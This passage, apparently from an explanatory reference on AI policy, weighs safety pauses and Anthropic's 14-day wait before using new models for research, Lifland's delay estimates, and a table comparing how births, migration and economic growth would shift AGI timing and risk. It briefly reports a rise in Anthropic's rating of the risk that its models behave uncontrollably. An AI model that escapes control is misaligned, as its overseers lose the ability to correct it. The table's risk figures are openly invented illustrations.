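After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it put new guardrails in place. So at least one company has used a pause for safety work, but because the pause was short and followed an embarrassing incident, it is weak evidence about what companies would do with an extra year.

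Extra time also doesn't make AI safer if capabilities advance faster than safety. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would behave uncontrollably from "very low" to "low", although it says it has always put a substantial part of its effort into studying and reducing such risks. If capability research doubles in speed and safety research stays at the same speed, researchers get half as much safety work done before each new level of capability.

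Independent evaluators have started work at Anthropic, though *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

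Lifland modelled how much delay these measures would cause, and the median results were small:

- Delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.
- If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait in place while AI took over AI research, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later.
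- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone such AI by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplies a 14-day wait by six more generations of models and gets 84 days, which he calls hopelessly inadequate. His total is about three times Lifland's because he assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that all progress stops during each wait.

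### What this means for four policies

The table compares four policies with two direct ways of slowing AI. It uses the earlier invented figures, in which each year of delay lowers the total risk by 0.4 points. It also assumes that computing power grows fivefold a year and research effort threefold. The delays for the two waiting periods come from Lifland. The other dates and all the risks are this reference's calculations.

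| Change | AGI's arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| More births from 2027 | Almost no change before 2050 | Almost no change |
| Migration that adds the equivalent of 1% more AI researchers | 1 day sooner | Up 0.001 points |
| The United States is 10% richer | 13 days sooner | Up 0.014 points |
| Low- and middle-income countries outside China are 10% richer | 2 or 3 days sooner | Up 0.003 points |
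| 14-day wait before using new models for research | 4 weeks later | Down 0.03 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months later | Down 0.12 to 0.17 points |

A government should judge support for births by whether it helps people have the children they want, what it costs, and how it affects pensions and the workforce. Extra children could substantially change when AGI arrives only if it is still far off in 2050. In that case, the slow case above suggests that an earlier arrival could lower the total risk as easily as raise it.

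Skilled migration can affect AI within months, but what the migrants work on matters more. Admitting safety researchers adds to preparation for AGI, but admitting people who design faster training methods leaves less time to prepare. Migration can also widen one country's lead, which gives its companies more time to pause and test their systems. It also raises the migrants' pay and increases research in every field, including medicine. A government worried about AI could keep those benefits and fund more safety research jobs.

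Making the United States 10 per cent richer would give each American about $9,200 more a year, or roughly $3 trillion in total. The added risk is small but not trivial, since 0.014 per cent of the world's population is over a million people. Giving up that growth would be a very expensive way to delay AGI. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay AGI 8 to 12 times as long as giving up the growth would, and its main drawback would be that AI companies couldn't use their newest models for capability research during the wait.

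**Health and growth aid to poor countries.** A child whose life is saved by a vaccine in 2027 can't affect AI research for about two decades, but the child and the family benefit immediately. Growth has a slightly larger effect on AI because it adds customers sooner. Making low- and middle-income countries outside China 10 per cent richer would give 5.4 billion people an average of $420 more a year and add AI risk equivalent to about 200,000 lives. If those countries have two-thirds of the world's deaths and higher incomes cut those deaths by 1 per cent, growth would save about 400,000 lives a year (this reference's own illustration). Someone who cares greatly about future generations might still worry about the extra 0.003 percentage points of risk, but a 60- to 90-day wait would lower the risk by about 50 times that amount without keeping anyone poor.
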